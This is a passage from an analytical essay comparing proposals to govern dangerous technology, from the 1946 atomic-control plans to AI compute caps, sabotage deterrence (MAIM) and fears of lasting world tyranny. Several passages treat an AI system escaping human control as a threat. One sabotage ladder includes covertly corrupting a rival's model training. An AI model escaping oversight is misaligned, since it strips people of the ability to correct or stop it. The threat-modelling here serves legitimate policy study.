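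That assurance, meant for Americans, was a good reason for the Soviet Union to refuse. It would have had to admit foreign geologists, hand over its uranium and give up its own bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. If the plan then broke down, the Soviet Union would have been left with nothing. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, addressed the commission on 19 June, according to the *Archive* of the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM). The Soviet counter-proposal reversed the order: the United States should get rid of its bombs first, and talks about controls and inspection could follow. The Americans would then have disarmed before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

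A government that expects the other side to cheat will accept neither order. Negotiators often get around this by having both sides give up a little at a time, so that neither is ever far ahead. This was hard in 1946 because only the United States had bombs, and the Soviet Union had nothing of equal value to give up at each stage.

On 30 December 1946 ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American plan. The plan needed unanimity, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Talks continued until 1948 without agreement.

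It is hard to say how much this failure proves, because Joseph Stalin was already building a bomb and might have rejected any plan that let foreigners inspect his country. Historians such as David Painter and Melvyn Leffler have also questioned whether the American offer was genuine. So nobody can tell whether the consultants' version, without Baruch's penalties, would have done better. But the dispute over the order of steps would have come up under either version, and it is likely to recur whenever one country leads in a technology and another is catching up.

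### Deudney's case against a monopoly of weapons

The political scientist Daniel Deudney agrees with Einstein and Russell that nuclear weapons make it too dangerous to leave states unrestrained, but he rejects their remedy. In *Bounding Power* (2007) he starts from an old republican idea that people are insecure both when nothing restrains them from harming each other and when nothing restrains their ruler. Putting every nuclear weapon into one world arsenal would end the danger from rival states, but it would give whoever controlled that arsenal more unchecked power than any ruler has ever had.

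Deudney's alternative is mutual restraint, in which several holders of power limit each other and nobody rules over them all. He calls this "negarchy", as a third category alongside anarchy and hierarchy. His main historical example is the United States before the Civil War. The states gave up the right to fight each other or conduct their own foreign policy, but they kept their own militias, and the central government had only a small army. The example is only partly encouraging, because that period ended in civil war.

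With nuclear weapons, mutual restraint means having fewer of them, making them slower to use and requiring more than one person to launch them. Deudney thinks this protects citizens as well as foreigners, because a weapon that a president can launch within minutes gives one person enormous power, even in a democracy.

Suppose two rivals stored their warheads a day's drive from their missiles, and each kept inspectors at the other's depots. Either side could still rearm, but the other's inspectors would see the lorries leave, and their government would have a day to talk or to rearm too. Neither side would therefore gain much by rearming first. Nor would either have to trust a world police force or give up its weapons to one.

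The 1946 plan fits this theory only in part. It would have spread the plants among countries so that nobody gained much by seizing them, which is a form of mutual restraint. But it would also have given a single agency all the uranium and all the research on explosives, which is the kind of concentration Deudney warns against. The agency could hardly have acted as a tyrant, though, because it could not have defended its own plants.

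Mutual restraint works only when few parties hold a technology, each can watch the others, and a lead of a day or a month isn't decisive. It would do little about a pathogen that one person could release. It might also fail with a technology that gives whoever gets it first a permanent advantage, as some people expect superintelligence to do.

### Subsidiarity

Catholic teaching offers another way to keep a world authority limited. Pope John XXIII published the encyclical *Pacem in Terris* in April 1963, about six months after the Cuban missile crisis. He argued that political authority exists to serve the common good, and that separate states with equal rights can no longer secure the parts of it that now concern the whole world. He concluded that the moral order requires a public authority whose reach matches the problems. He insisted that nations set it up by consent, because an authority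 that powerful countries imposed by force would serve those countries' interests, or at least seem to.

John XXIII limited this authority by subsidiarity, the principle that a larger body should do only what smaller ones cannot do well themselves. The Church had long applied it to families, towns and national governments. He extended it to the relationship between states and the world authority, which would aim to create conditions in which states could do their own work more safely, without taking that work over.

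In *Caritas in Veritate* (2009), written during the financial crisis, Benedict XVI called for a "true world political authority" with the power to make states comply with its decisions. He also warned that global governance without subsidiarity could become tyrannical. But he gave this authority many tasks, including to manage the world economy, bring about disarmament, ensure food security, protect the environment and regulate migration.

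That list shows the difficulty of relying on subsidiarity to keep an authority small. The principle gives a reason to leave schools and local policing alone, but it also justifies a new task whenever somebody shows that states cannot handle a problem separately. The authority would probably take on more tasks if it could decide the limits of its own powers, while leaving that decision to states would let them refuse any task they disliked. A skeleton authority would need a stricter rule, such as a short list of tasks in its charter that could be lengthened only by a new agreement among the members. But as the trouble with denaturing shows, a list that is hard to change can soon be out of date.

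### Designs for AI

AI makes this difficulty much worse, because the methods change every year and the same chips can serve a hospital or a weapons laboratory. Several people have nevertheless proposed an "IAEA for AI". In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, suggested that an international authority should inspect and audit any project above some threshold of ability or computing power, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said he liked the idea. The IAEA is a modest model, because it checks programmes that nations run themselves. The consultants of 1946 thought this arrangement could not work alone.

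A treaty ban would go further. Andrea Miotti, who campaigns against the development of superintelligence, co-wrote *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The proposed treaty's main provision would forbid anyone to develop AI systems using more than a set amount of compute. It would also protect whistleblowers and provide for talks on an agency to enforce the cap. In 2026, Miotti was still calling for a ban by treaty.

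The most detailed design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until people know how to build it safely. They think even a 10% chance of extinction would justify this. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences put at least a 10% chance on an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform people at everything. But the survey measures opinion, and much of the agreement's burden would be hard to defend to someone who thinks the real chance is one in ten thousand.

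The draft controls AI by counting the arithmetic operations that go into training a system, known as FLOP:

- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a system without asking.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers need approval, and inspectors monitor the work.
- Above 10^24, training is illegal.
- For further training of a system that already exists, the limit is lower, at 10^23.

The draft's upper limit is low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, four times as many as the draft would allow. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows at what scale the danger begins.

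To enforce these limits, the authority would have to know where the chips are. The draft therefore requires any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which are standard Nvidia AI chips, to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. At their full theoretical speed of about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, they would take two years to reach the upper limit but only about a week to reach the lower one.

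This might be enough if AI methods stood still, but Scher and colleagues report that better methods have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability each year to about a third of the previous year's amount. After four years at that rate, training a system that once took 10^24 operations would take about 1.2 × 10^22, and the sixteen unmonitored chips could do it in nine days. After a few more years, ordinary computers might be able to do it. That would be roughly the situation the consultants of 1946 were glad to avoid, with the dangerous material found everywhere.

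The draft would therefore restrict research on improving the training of general-purpose AI, training it outside monitored facilities, and designing more efficient AI chips. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. This may be practical, since the leading AI companies have perhaps 5,000 technical staff between them. It also has a precedent in American law, which since 1946 has treated many facts about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment of discovery. But an authority that began by counting chips would then be deciding what some scientists may publish and teach. The draft exempts narrow applications such as medical diagnosis, and Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They include the restrictions because they think the ban would otherwise fail within years, which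 follows from their figures.

*AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* is closer to the idea of 1946. It describes an international organisation that would gather most of the world's most advanced AI computing power into a few secure facilities and coordinate development there. Member states would watch the facilities and could step in if a system exceeded the agreed limits. Early decision-making would follow the model of the European Coal and Steel Community, which put the coal and steel industries of former enemies under a common authority. As with the atomic plants, a computing centre outside the organisation would look suspicious whatever it was doing. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* addresses the separate question of who should build the technology.

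The philosopher William MacAskill would leave more decisions for later. His proposal for a global convention to govern the intelligence explosion, which Forethought's *Articles by William MacAskill* dates to 26 January 2026, begins by defining a threshold that marks the start of such an explosion. Besides AI systems that escape control, he worries that a government whose army and police are machines might no longer need its citizens' cooperation, and that states might race to claim resources in space. He also asks how to regulate weapons that nobody has invented yet and what rights digital minds should have. Governments are more likely to act once they can see the problem, but if they waited for the threshold, they would have to settle these large questions when events were moving fastest. The agenda is also so broad that the resulting body might not be a skeleton authority.

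| Design | Activity under control | Who must join | How others find cheating | What happens to a state that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acheson–Lilienthal plan | Mining of uranium and thorium, production of bomb material, weapons research | In practice, every country with ore or heavy industry | Any mine or plant outside the authority is a violation | Other states get a warning and decide what to do |
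| Baruch Plan | The same | The same, above all the Soviet Union | The same, with more emphasis on inspection | Penalties for violators, which nobody can veto |
| "IAEA for AI" | AI projects above a threshold | Countries with leading developers | Inspections and audits | Nothing settled; the IAEA itself can only report |
| Miotti's 2023 treaty | Training above a compute cap | As many states as will ratify | Whistleblowers, and an agency still to be negotiated | Nothing until states agree on enforcement |
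| Shared computing facilities | Most of the compute for advanced AI | The main AI powers | Tracking of chips, joint monitoring | Intervention to stop development beyond the limits |
| MIRI's draft | Large training runs, AI chips, some research | The United States and China, then nearly everyone | Intelligence, chip tracking, inspections, whistleblowers | No AI chips, then sanctions, then sabotage or military force |
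| MacAskill's convention | Whatever the convention takes up after the threshold | For negotiation | For negotiation | For negotiation |

### The state that refuses

A state that stays out of an ordinary treaty has no obligations under it. It may lose some trade or goodwill, but it can continue the forbidden activity. A skeleton authority cannot allow this, because a single holdout could cause the harm that everyone else has agreed to prevent. The last column of the table is therefore the most important test of a design, and several of the AI proposals have little in it.

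Under MIRI's draft, only members could own or run AI chips above the permitted amounts. This would give the authority strong leverage, since a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, most of them in Taiwan. Taiwan could take part without signing, as it already does with nuclear inspections. A state that could not buy chips would have to learn to make them, which is slow and hard to hide. So far the plan is much like the ore monopoly of 1946, and it might restrain most countries without violence.

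If a state pressed on regardless, any member with credible evidence could, as a last resort, take "protective actions", including cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. The other members would agree in advance not to treat such an attack as aggression, and a member that used force would have to explain its purpose publicly and stop once the danger had passed. Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. The basis is weak because the article refers to an armed attack, and training an AI system isn't one. Members of a treaty also can't sign away the rights of a country that never joined. A strike on a non-member would have a much stronger legal basis with the Security Council's approval, but any permanent member could veto it.

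The warning that satisfied the consultants of 1946 would not be enough for MIRI. If a country had seized an atomic plant, its rivals could have started building bombs too, and the world would have returned to an arms race, which is bad but survivable. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) holds that the most likely result of a superhuman AI is catastrophe, whoever builds it. On that view, other countries have to act before the project succeeds. They may also have less time. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that already has chips might be able to build superintelligence quickly. They considered destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them, which might extend the warning to a decade or more, but judged that this would sacrifice too much useful AI.

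The hardest cases are the two countries that would run the system, the United States and China. They would be the first members of the Executive Council, which would govern the agreement and could act only by consensus. The council would have to approve every surprise inspection of a suspected site. A country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in and could face up to 20 such visits a year. But the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries keep their own intelligence operations, barring them from interfering with each other's satellites, and having members offer asylum to whistleblowers.

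The design is in effect an authority over most of the world, but between the United States and China it is closer to an arms treaty, relying on each side watching the other and being able to retaliate. Deudney might recognise this as mutual restraint, at least among the powerful. To other countries it could look like rule by two governments they did not elect, and John XXIII's condition that nations should freely consent would be difficult to meet if those that refused to join faced a ban on chips and the threat of air strikes. Scher and colleagues expect the council to grow as other powers bargain for seats. Each new member would make the council more legitimate, but would also have a veto that it could use to block inspections of its own territory.

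## The case that treaties and rivalry between states are enough

Under MIRI's draft agreement, the United States and China would mostly watch and restrain each other. Some people think states can control every dangerous technology in roughly this way, with no authority above them. They argue that a government keeps an agreement when it would lose more than it gained by breaking it, and that where there is no agreement, fear of a rival's response makes it careful, so governments don't have to trust each other or mean well.

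### Agreements without an enforcer

In 1795 the philosopher Immanuel Kant proposed a federation that would protect its members' freedom without acquiring any state-like power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wanted its members to be republics because he thought republics were less likely to go to war without good reason. In the 1980s political scientists worked out how agreements could hold even among governments that care only about themselves.

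In *How to Promote Cooperation*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod traced his interest in the subject to the risk of nuclear war. He held two tournaments in which computer programs played the same game against each other many times. A program could score more in any single round by cheating, but Tit for Tat, one of the simplest entries, won both tournaments by cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's last move. Axelrod concluded that egoists can cooperate without a central authority, as long as they care enough about their future dealings with each other.

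Suppose two states have agreed not to build some weapon, and each decides every year whether to comply. If both comply, each gets a benefit of 3. If both cheat, they end up in an arms race and get 1 each. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If they made this choice only once, both would cheat, because a state gets more by cheating whether the other complies (5 instead of 3) or cheats (1 instead of 0).

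Now suppose that once either side catches the other cheating, both abandon the agreement for good. Whether cheating still pays depends on the discount factor (*d*), which is what a benefit next year is worth to a government compared with the same benefit now. The totals over all future years are:

- for complying, 3 / (1 − *d*);
- for cheating, 5 + *d* / (1 − *d*).

At a discount factor of 0.9, complying is worth 30 and cheating 14. At 0.3, cheating is worth 5.4 and complying 4.3. The two are equal at 0.5, so the agreement holds if both governments value next year at least half as much as this one.

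Slow detection makes this harder, because the cheater collects 5 every year until the other side finds out. If detection takes *k* years, the discount factor must be at least 0.5^(1/*k*).

| Years before the other side reacts | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.93 |

The discount factor must also include the chance that the agreement stops mattering, perhaps because a new invention makes the weapon obsolete. If a government discounts the future by 5% a year and sees a 10% chance each year of this happening, its discount factor is about 0.86. It would comply if its rival could catch it cheating within four years, but not if that took five.

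The same arithmetic gives this camp a good argument against putting enforcement first. Suppose detection takes ten years, and states make the punishment much harsher, so that a cheater gets −5 instead of 1 in each year after discovery. The discount factor needed to deter cheating falls only from 0.93 to 0.85. Cutting the delay to two years, with the original punishment, lowers it to 0.71. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that good inspectors (step three on the scale of powers) can sometimes do more to deter cheating than the power to punish a great power (step five), which is much harder to create.

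False alarms also matter, because under the rule above one mistaken accusation ends the agreement for ever. Tit for Tat lets states resume cooperation, but it requires a discount factor of at least about 0.67, because otherwise a state would gain by cheating every other year and restoring good terms in between.

Governments can make cooperation more likely. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, stressed that states must be able to tell cooperation from cheating, and looked for ways to make them give more weight to future dealings. One way is to divide a large bargain into small steps, which would have been hard in 1946. The political scientist Robert Keohane argued that states set up international organisations largely for such practical reasons. An organisation can collect information, define violations and give governments a reputation to lose, so a state that cheats on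 one treaty may find it harder to get others to sign the next.

### Many bodies in place of one

If agreements can hold without an enforcer, no single body needs to run them all. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, studied communities that shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. Many had managed them for generations without a central regulator, using their own monitors and penalties that started small. She called a system "polycentric" if it has many decision-making bodies that act independently but take account of each other. She later applied the idea to climate change, arguing that cities, regions and countries should not wait for a global agreement before acting.

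For dangerous technology, this would mean a separate body for each danger, as the Montreal Protocol covers chemicals that damage the ozone layer and the Non-Proliferation Treaty covers nuclear weapons. If one body chooses a bad rule, the damage is limited to its own field, and the other bodies can still copy whatever works. A government that blocks one body also doesn't block them all, as it could with a veto in a single authority built like the Security Council.

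In *The AI power paradox* (2023), the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection, proposed at least three institutions to govern AI. A scientific panel would advise governments on what AI can do and what risks it poses, as an existing UN panel does for climate change. An arms-control arrangement, mainly between the United States and China, would monitor advanced chips and data centres, perhaps with a third party to police it. A Geotechnology Stability Board, modelled on the body through which central banks and finance ministries watch for financial crises, would respond when AI caused dangerous disruption. Companies would sign the agreements alongside states, because they understand and control the technology better than governments do, but states would make the final decisions.

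This is hard to reconcile with Bremmer and Suleyman's other claim, that the governance of AI "can have no gaps". They think a single dangerous AI system that escapes control could undo everyone's work, whereas each country's cut in emissions helps the climate even if others do nothing. If each of the UN's 193 members had an independent 99% chance of preventing such an escape, the chance that all of them would succeed is only 14%. So they want their board to have the power to take down an extremely dangerous AI model posted online, or to direct national authorities to do so. A board that can direct national authorities is close to a skeleton authority, even if it has only one job.

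Overlapping monitoring is the best answer to gaps in oversight. A chip supplier, a cloud company and a national regulator might each notice the same illegal project. If each had an 80% chance of noticing it, and they relied on independent information, the project would escape all three less than 1% of the time. But this works only in countries that let these bodies operate. A state that keeps them out is restrained mainly by fear of how its rivals will respond.

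### Nuclear deterrence

Kenneth Waltz thought that fear of retaliation was enough to prevent nuclear war. Leaders considering a conventional war can hope for a quick victory with few losses, and they often misjudge their chances. When they face a nuclear war, they can hardly miss what is at stake. An attacker doesn't need to be certain of retaliation to be deterred, because even a small chance of losing several cities outweighs almost anything it could win. The defender therefore needs only a modest arsenal that would survive an attack. In 1981 Waltz even argued that a slow spread of nuclear weapons to more states would make war less likely.

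History partly supports him. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other openly, despite crises over Berlin and Cuba. But Soviet and Chinese troops clashed on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan have fought several times since both tested nuclear weapons, most recently in 2025. None of these fights became a full-scale war. Deterrence apparently limits how far nuclear states escalate a conflict, though it doesn't stop them from fighting.

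The absence of nuclear war so far can't show that deterrence is safe. The Soviet Union became the second state with nuclear weapons 77 years ago. If the risk of nuclear war had been 5% every year since then, the chance of avoiding one would have been about 2%, so a risk that high is hard to believe. At 1% a year the chance would have been 46%, so the actual history would be unsurprising. Someone who trusts deterrence has to accept that the risk may be around 1% a year, or give another reason to think it is lower.

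### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) applied this reasoning to AI. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the research organisation Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They called their idea "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction".

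A state that builds superintelligence first could lose control of it, which would endanger every other state, or keep control and perhaps gain weapons that leave its rivals at its mercy. The rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeds. They also have the means, because the largest AI systems depend on huge data centres that are easy to find and that nobody can currently defend against hypersonic missiles. Building underground would take three to five times as long and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in. So a state that expects sabotage has little reason to try for dominance.

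Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of escalating responses. The first is spying, followed by hidden sabotage, such as corrupting a system's training so that it performs worse than expected. The victim might not notice, because training is unpredictable anyway. Next come open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, then physical attacks on them, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI.

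They believe that the superpowers are already in this position and that no treaty was needed to create it, but they would use agreements to make it less dangerous. States would say in advance what they would attack and how, build large data centres far from cities, and let inspectors confirm that a facility runs ordinary services. States could also agree not to fortify their data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. The boldest suggestion is a joint off-switch.

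Under the proposal from Hendrycks and colleagues, each state judges for itself whether a rival has gone too far. Unlike MIRI's draft, it has no initial ban and no council to decide what counts as a violation. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary halt because they think military rivals would not keep to it without a threat of force.

### Detection, red lines and escalation

The comparison with nuclear weapons drew the most criticism. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney named seven things that make nuclear deterrence reliable and found that AI lacks, or might lack, most of them.

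| Nuclear deterrence | Sabotage of AI projects |
|---|---|
| A launch is an unmistakable red line | Nobody has agreed how much AI progress is too much |
| Each side can see an attack coming | Rivals may hide a project or misjudge its abilities |
| The victim knows who attacked | An AI-run attack could imitate another country's methods |
| Enough weapons survive to strike back | Unknown |
| Retaliation almost certainly gets through | Sabotage may fail, and the owner can rebuild or move |
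| The weapons do nothing by themselves | An AI system might escape control |
| Both sides understand all this | Not yet |

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that the comparison is partly irrelevant. Nuclear deterrence threatens revenge after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds, so it matters little whether anyone could retaliate afterwards or identify the saboteur. That is fair, but it makes the first two rows more important, because a saboteur has to recognise a danger that does not exist yet, rather than a nuclear attack.

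Jason Ross Arnold pressed this point in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better methods, which are much harder to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong system that it had built cheaply. A government might miss the next such advance, or it might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistake this for a bid for dominance, and attack. More spying would not fully solve the problem, because the spies could also steal the technology, and the other side would have to treat them as a threat. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that any race to superintelligence would have these dangers, and that inspections and regular talks would at least reduce them. They are right about the race, but if attacks become an accepted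 response to suspicion, a false alarm is also more likely to lead to an attack.

Hendrycks's preferred red line is fully automated AI research, in which a large fleet of AI systems develops its own successors without people. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis, objected that this line comes very late. AI takes over research gradually, so it may never be obvious that a rival has crossed the line, and by the time it is, there might be only weeks left. Abecassis also argued that the plan is circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to threaten sabotage but is supposed to get those inspections by threatening sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that most projections give automated research months or years to reach superintelligence, and that deterrence can work with vague lines. American generals have never said exactly how bad a cyberattack on the power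 grid would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested them.

This example also supports the critics' case. Wildeford and Delaney pointed out that the United States suggested in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China would have to consider that before attacking an American data centre, and might decide that American dominance was the smaller risk. The threat of sabotage could then fail as a deterrent when it was most needed.

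It is also unclear how much sabotage achieves. Developers can restore a damaged system from a saved copy. MIRI noted that Stuxnet, the best-known act of cyber-sabotage, probably affected only about 11% of the Iranian uranium centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games that Abecassis had seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both carried on, but more slowly. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, raised the more basic problem that a state loses its project whether it gives it up or a rival destroys it, so it might as well keep going. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that keeping going would still be expensive, since the state would have to protect its project at every stage, and that its refusal to negotiate would justify stronger measures. But stronger measures would bring the states closer to war.

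Hendrycks and Khoja defend MAIM as a temporary measure, not as a permanent substitute for stronger institutions. They hope it will hold for some years, until states can move to a more stable arrangement that they can verify. If it works, it could lead to the kind of agreement with inspections that a skeleton authority would also need.

### Prizes too large to deter, and attackers with no address

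The repeated game assumes that there is always a next round, but if one side can win for good, the other never gets to punish it. Suppose that holding back is still worth 3 a year, a successful bid for dominance is worth 100 a year from then on, and a failed bid leaves the state with 1 a year. The discount factor makes no difference, because all three payoffs last forever. The bid is worth making if it has more than about a 2% chance of success, so sabotage would have to work 98% of the time to deter it. If dominance were worth only 10 a year, sabotage that worked 78% of the time would be enough.

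Some of this camp would therefore try to make a lead in AI less valuable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons, without restricting the pace of AI. Their colleague Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers restraint on both sides, reassurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. These strategies look more promising if a lead turns out to be worth less than Hendrycks fears. Wildeford and Delaney give some reasons to think it will: China was only about six months behind when they wrote, it could probably steal the leading systems, and nuclear forces might survive even an AI-assisted attack. Hendrycks and Khoja object that once AI does the research, a lead of a few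 months could become overwhelming. Few questions matter more to this position than how much a lead is worth, which nobody can yet measure.

Bostrom's "safe first strike", which leaves the victim unable to retaliate, raises a similar problem. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that AI could make one possible by locating missile submarines, or by improving missile defences enough to stop any surviving missiles. Jervis argues in *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (1978) that cooperation is more likely when defence has the advantage over attack and when states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. The second condition is hard to meet for engineered pathogens, because work on a vaccine can look much like work on a weapon. It is also hard to meet for AI, because the same chips serve both defence and attack.

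Deterrence is weakest against attackers such as terrorist groups, which have no cities to threaten. The best reply is that every group operates on some state's territory, so other states can hold that state's government responsible, which gives it a reason to police its own people. This might work for a weapon that needs a large plant, but it would work less well for a pathogen, whose origin can be hard to establish. A threat to punish the responsible government does little to deter if states can't agree which government that is, and scientists and governments still disagree about where Covid-19 came from.

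Hendrycks and colleagues would keep dangerous AI away from such groups without relying on deterrence. They would track chips, guard the most capable systems against theft, and have companies block harmful requests. This becomes harder as better methods reduce the computing power AI needs, which is also a problem for MIRI's draft.

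## The case that a world government would be the greater danger

Treaties and deterrence leave gaps, especially against small groups with no territory to threaten. Many opponents of world government accept these gaps. They argue that a world government could do more harm than the weapons it controlled, and that the harm might never end.

The argument applies most directly to a full world state. It counts against a limited authority only if that authority would grow into a world state. The history of federations and international organisations gives some evidence on whether it would.

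### Tyranny with nowhere to go

In 1795 Kant predicted that laws would lose their force as a government extended its reach, and that one power ruling everyone would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. The American philosopher John Rawls followed Kant in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he expected a world government to be either a global despotism or a fragile empire, torn by civil strife as regions fought for their freedom.

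This could happen even if the founders meant well. A national government that mistreats its people loses some of them to its neighbours, along with their money and skills. Exiles organise against it from abroad, and in extreme cases a foreign army removes it. Under a world government, all these restraints would disappear.

The political theorist Hannah Arendt, who fled Nazi Germany in 1933 and was stateless for years, wrote in an essay on the philosopher Karl Jaspers that a single sovereign force with all the means of violence would be a nightmare of tyranny and the end of political life as people know it. She didn't think democracy would necessarily prevent such tyranny. In *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), she warned that a highly organised humanity might one day decide by majority vote that it would be better off without some of its members.

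Michael Walzer, another American political theorist, is more concerned about uniformity. He thinks some cultures and most orthodox religions can survive only if they keep some distance from everyone else, which a global state's common rules would not allow. He also thinks people's values differ so much that many separate governments can pursue them better than one could.

One reply is that Kant was attacking a "universal monarchy", in which one superpower absorbs all the other states, rather than world government in general (Kleingeld, 2006, *Kant's Theory of Peace*). He still thought reason required a federal "state of states" that could enforce common laws. On Kleingeld's reading, Kant recommended a voluntary league because it was the only acceptable way to reach that federation.

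Kant ruled out forcing states into a union because, unlike people without any government, they already have laws of their own. Forcing a state to join overrides its citizens' right to decide how they live together, even if their present ruler is a despot. Kleingeld compares this to a policy of freeing someone from an abusive marriage and then assigning them a better spouse. The comparison is a strong objection to Russell's plan to threaten countries that refused to join, and to any AI treaty that a few powers impose on the rest, but not to a federation that countries join freely.

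Other philosophers reply that Rawls's choice between a world state and separate states is too crude. Thomas Pogge would give states final authority over some matters and a world body, with its own means of enforcement, final authority over others. Charles Jones accepts that a world government might become tyrannical but points out that sovereign states often violate their own citizens' rights. The freedom to leave a country also protects people less if no other country will let them in, as Arendt's own years without a state show.

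Divided powers are a good answer to Rawls, who had in mind a government with all the usual powers of a central state. They answer Arendt less well, because if only the centre has an army, a constitutional division of lawmaking power lasts only as long as the centre respects it. A skeleton authority largely avoids this objection because countries would keep their own armies.

### Why totalitarian regimes ended

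In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan considers how long a world tyranny would last. He defines totalitarian regimes as those that try to remake human nature through an all-embracing ideology, a single party, police terror, and control of the economy, the media and the armed forces. Such regimes killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but the main ones didn't last long, and Caplan asks whether that was luck.

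Nazi Germany fell only because it lost a war. Stalin and Mao Zedong both ruled until they died, and their governments were very secure even while millions of people starved. Caplan doesn't think economic failure forced reform, because conditions were comparatively good when it began. He thinks the weak point was succession. Nikita Khrushchev, Deng Xiaoping and Mikhail Gorbachev came to power inside the system but were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to it.

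Caplan thinks they changed their minds mainly because freer countries existed next door. Party officials travelled more than anyone else, and they could see that people abroad were richer and happier. A totalitarian regime can try to shield its future leaders from foreign influence by closing its borders, as Albania did and North Korea still does. But then it can't borrow ideas, and it eventually falls so far behind that its rivals could remove it at little risk to themselves.

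The officials of a totalitarian world government would have no other government to compare it with, and it could stagnate for centuries without falling behind a rival. Caplan therefore regards movement towards world government as the most dangerous political development. He also distrusts the usual argument for it, because totalitarian movements typically claim that the world faces a grave danger that only great sacrifices can overcome.

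He estimated the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for at least another thousand:

| Assumption | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None (his overall estimate) | 5% |
| Cheap genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
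| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

Caplan didn't derive these numbers from a model or data set. He admits that they involve guesswork and says he gives them to show how seriously he takes each risk. They don't fit together very well. If a single world state has a 25% chance of becoming a lasting tyranny, and the overall chance of such a tyranny is 5%, then the chance that a world state forms can be at most 20%. Yet in the same chapter he says that world government seems likely to emerge over a few centuries. If "likely" means even 50%, his overall estimate should be at least 12.5%, unless he was thinking of a loose union whose members would still count as countries.

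A world might have only one country because a tyrant conquered all the others, in which case the tyranny caused the unification. So the table also doesn't show that founding a world government raises the risk 250 times. Caplan thinks any world government would begin democratically. Bostrom disagreed in correspondence with him, suggesting that a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might let one country subjugate the others, and that a democratic world government might protect people against this better than the present system does. Caplan answered that modern communications would prevent anyone from monopolising a breakthrough for long enough to conquer the others.

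Caplan's history is also open to question. Stalin might have had any of his heirs shot, which gave them a reason to end the terror that had nothing to do with foreign prosperity. Officials in a world tyranny would have the same reason. North Korea has lasted for more than 75 years and three generations of one family, even though it borders a rich and free South Korea. Foreign rivals can also help a tyrant. When Caplan previewed his argument on Econlib (2005), a reader pointed out that a world government would have no foreign enemy to use as an excuse for emergency powers. Another reader replied that officials already ignore constitutional limits and would do so much more readily if nobody could leave.

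These points weaken the claim that totalitarian rule ends because of rival states, but they don't refute it. Foreign armies removed Hitler, and comparisons with other countries demoralised the Soviet elite. Even if the chance of a world tyranny lasting a thousand years were only half of Caplan's 25%, that would be a very large risk to take on purpose.

### What AI would change

Caplan doubted that better surveillance would make totalitarian regimes last longer. After Stalin, the Soviet Union kept its people in fear by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. The real threat to the regime came from party members with secret doubts, which cameras can't detect. Caplan worried more about brain scans or genetic tests that could screen out such people, and about medicine that could keep a dictator alive indefinitely.

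AI surveillance could do some of what he expected brain scans to do. In 1989 the East German secret police employed about 91,000 people to watch a population of 16 million, and they could read only a small fraction of what people wrote. An AI system could read every message an official had ever sent and look for signs of disloyalty. It might still miss someone who kept quiet until he reached the top, but doubters would at least have more trouble finding each other.

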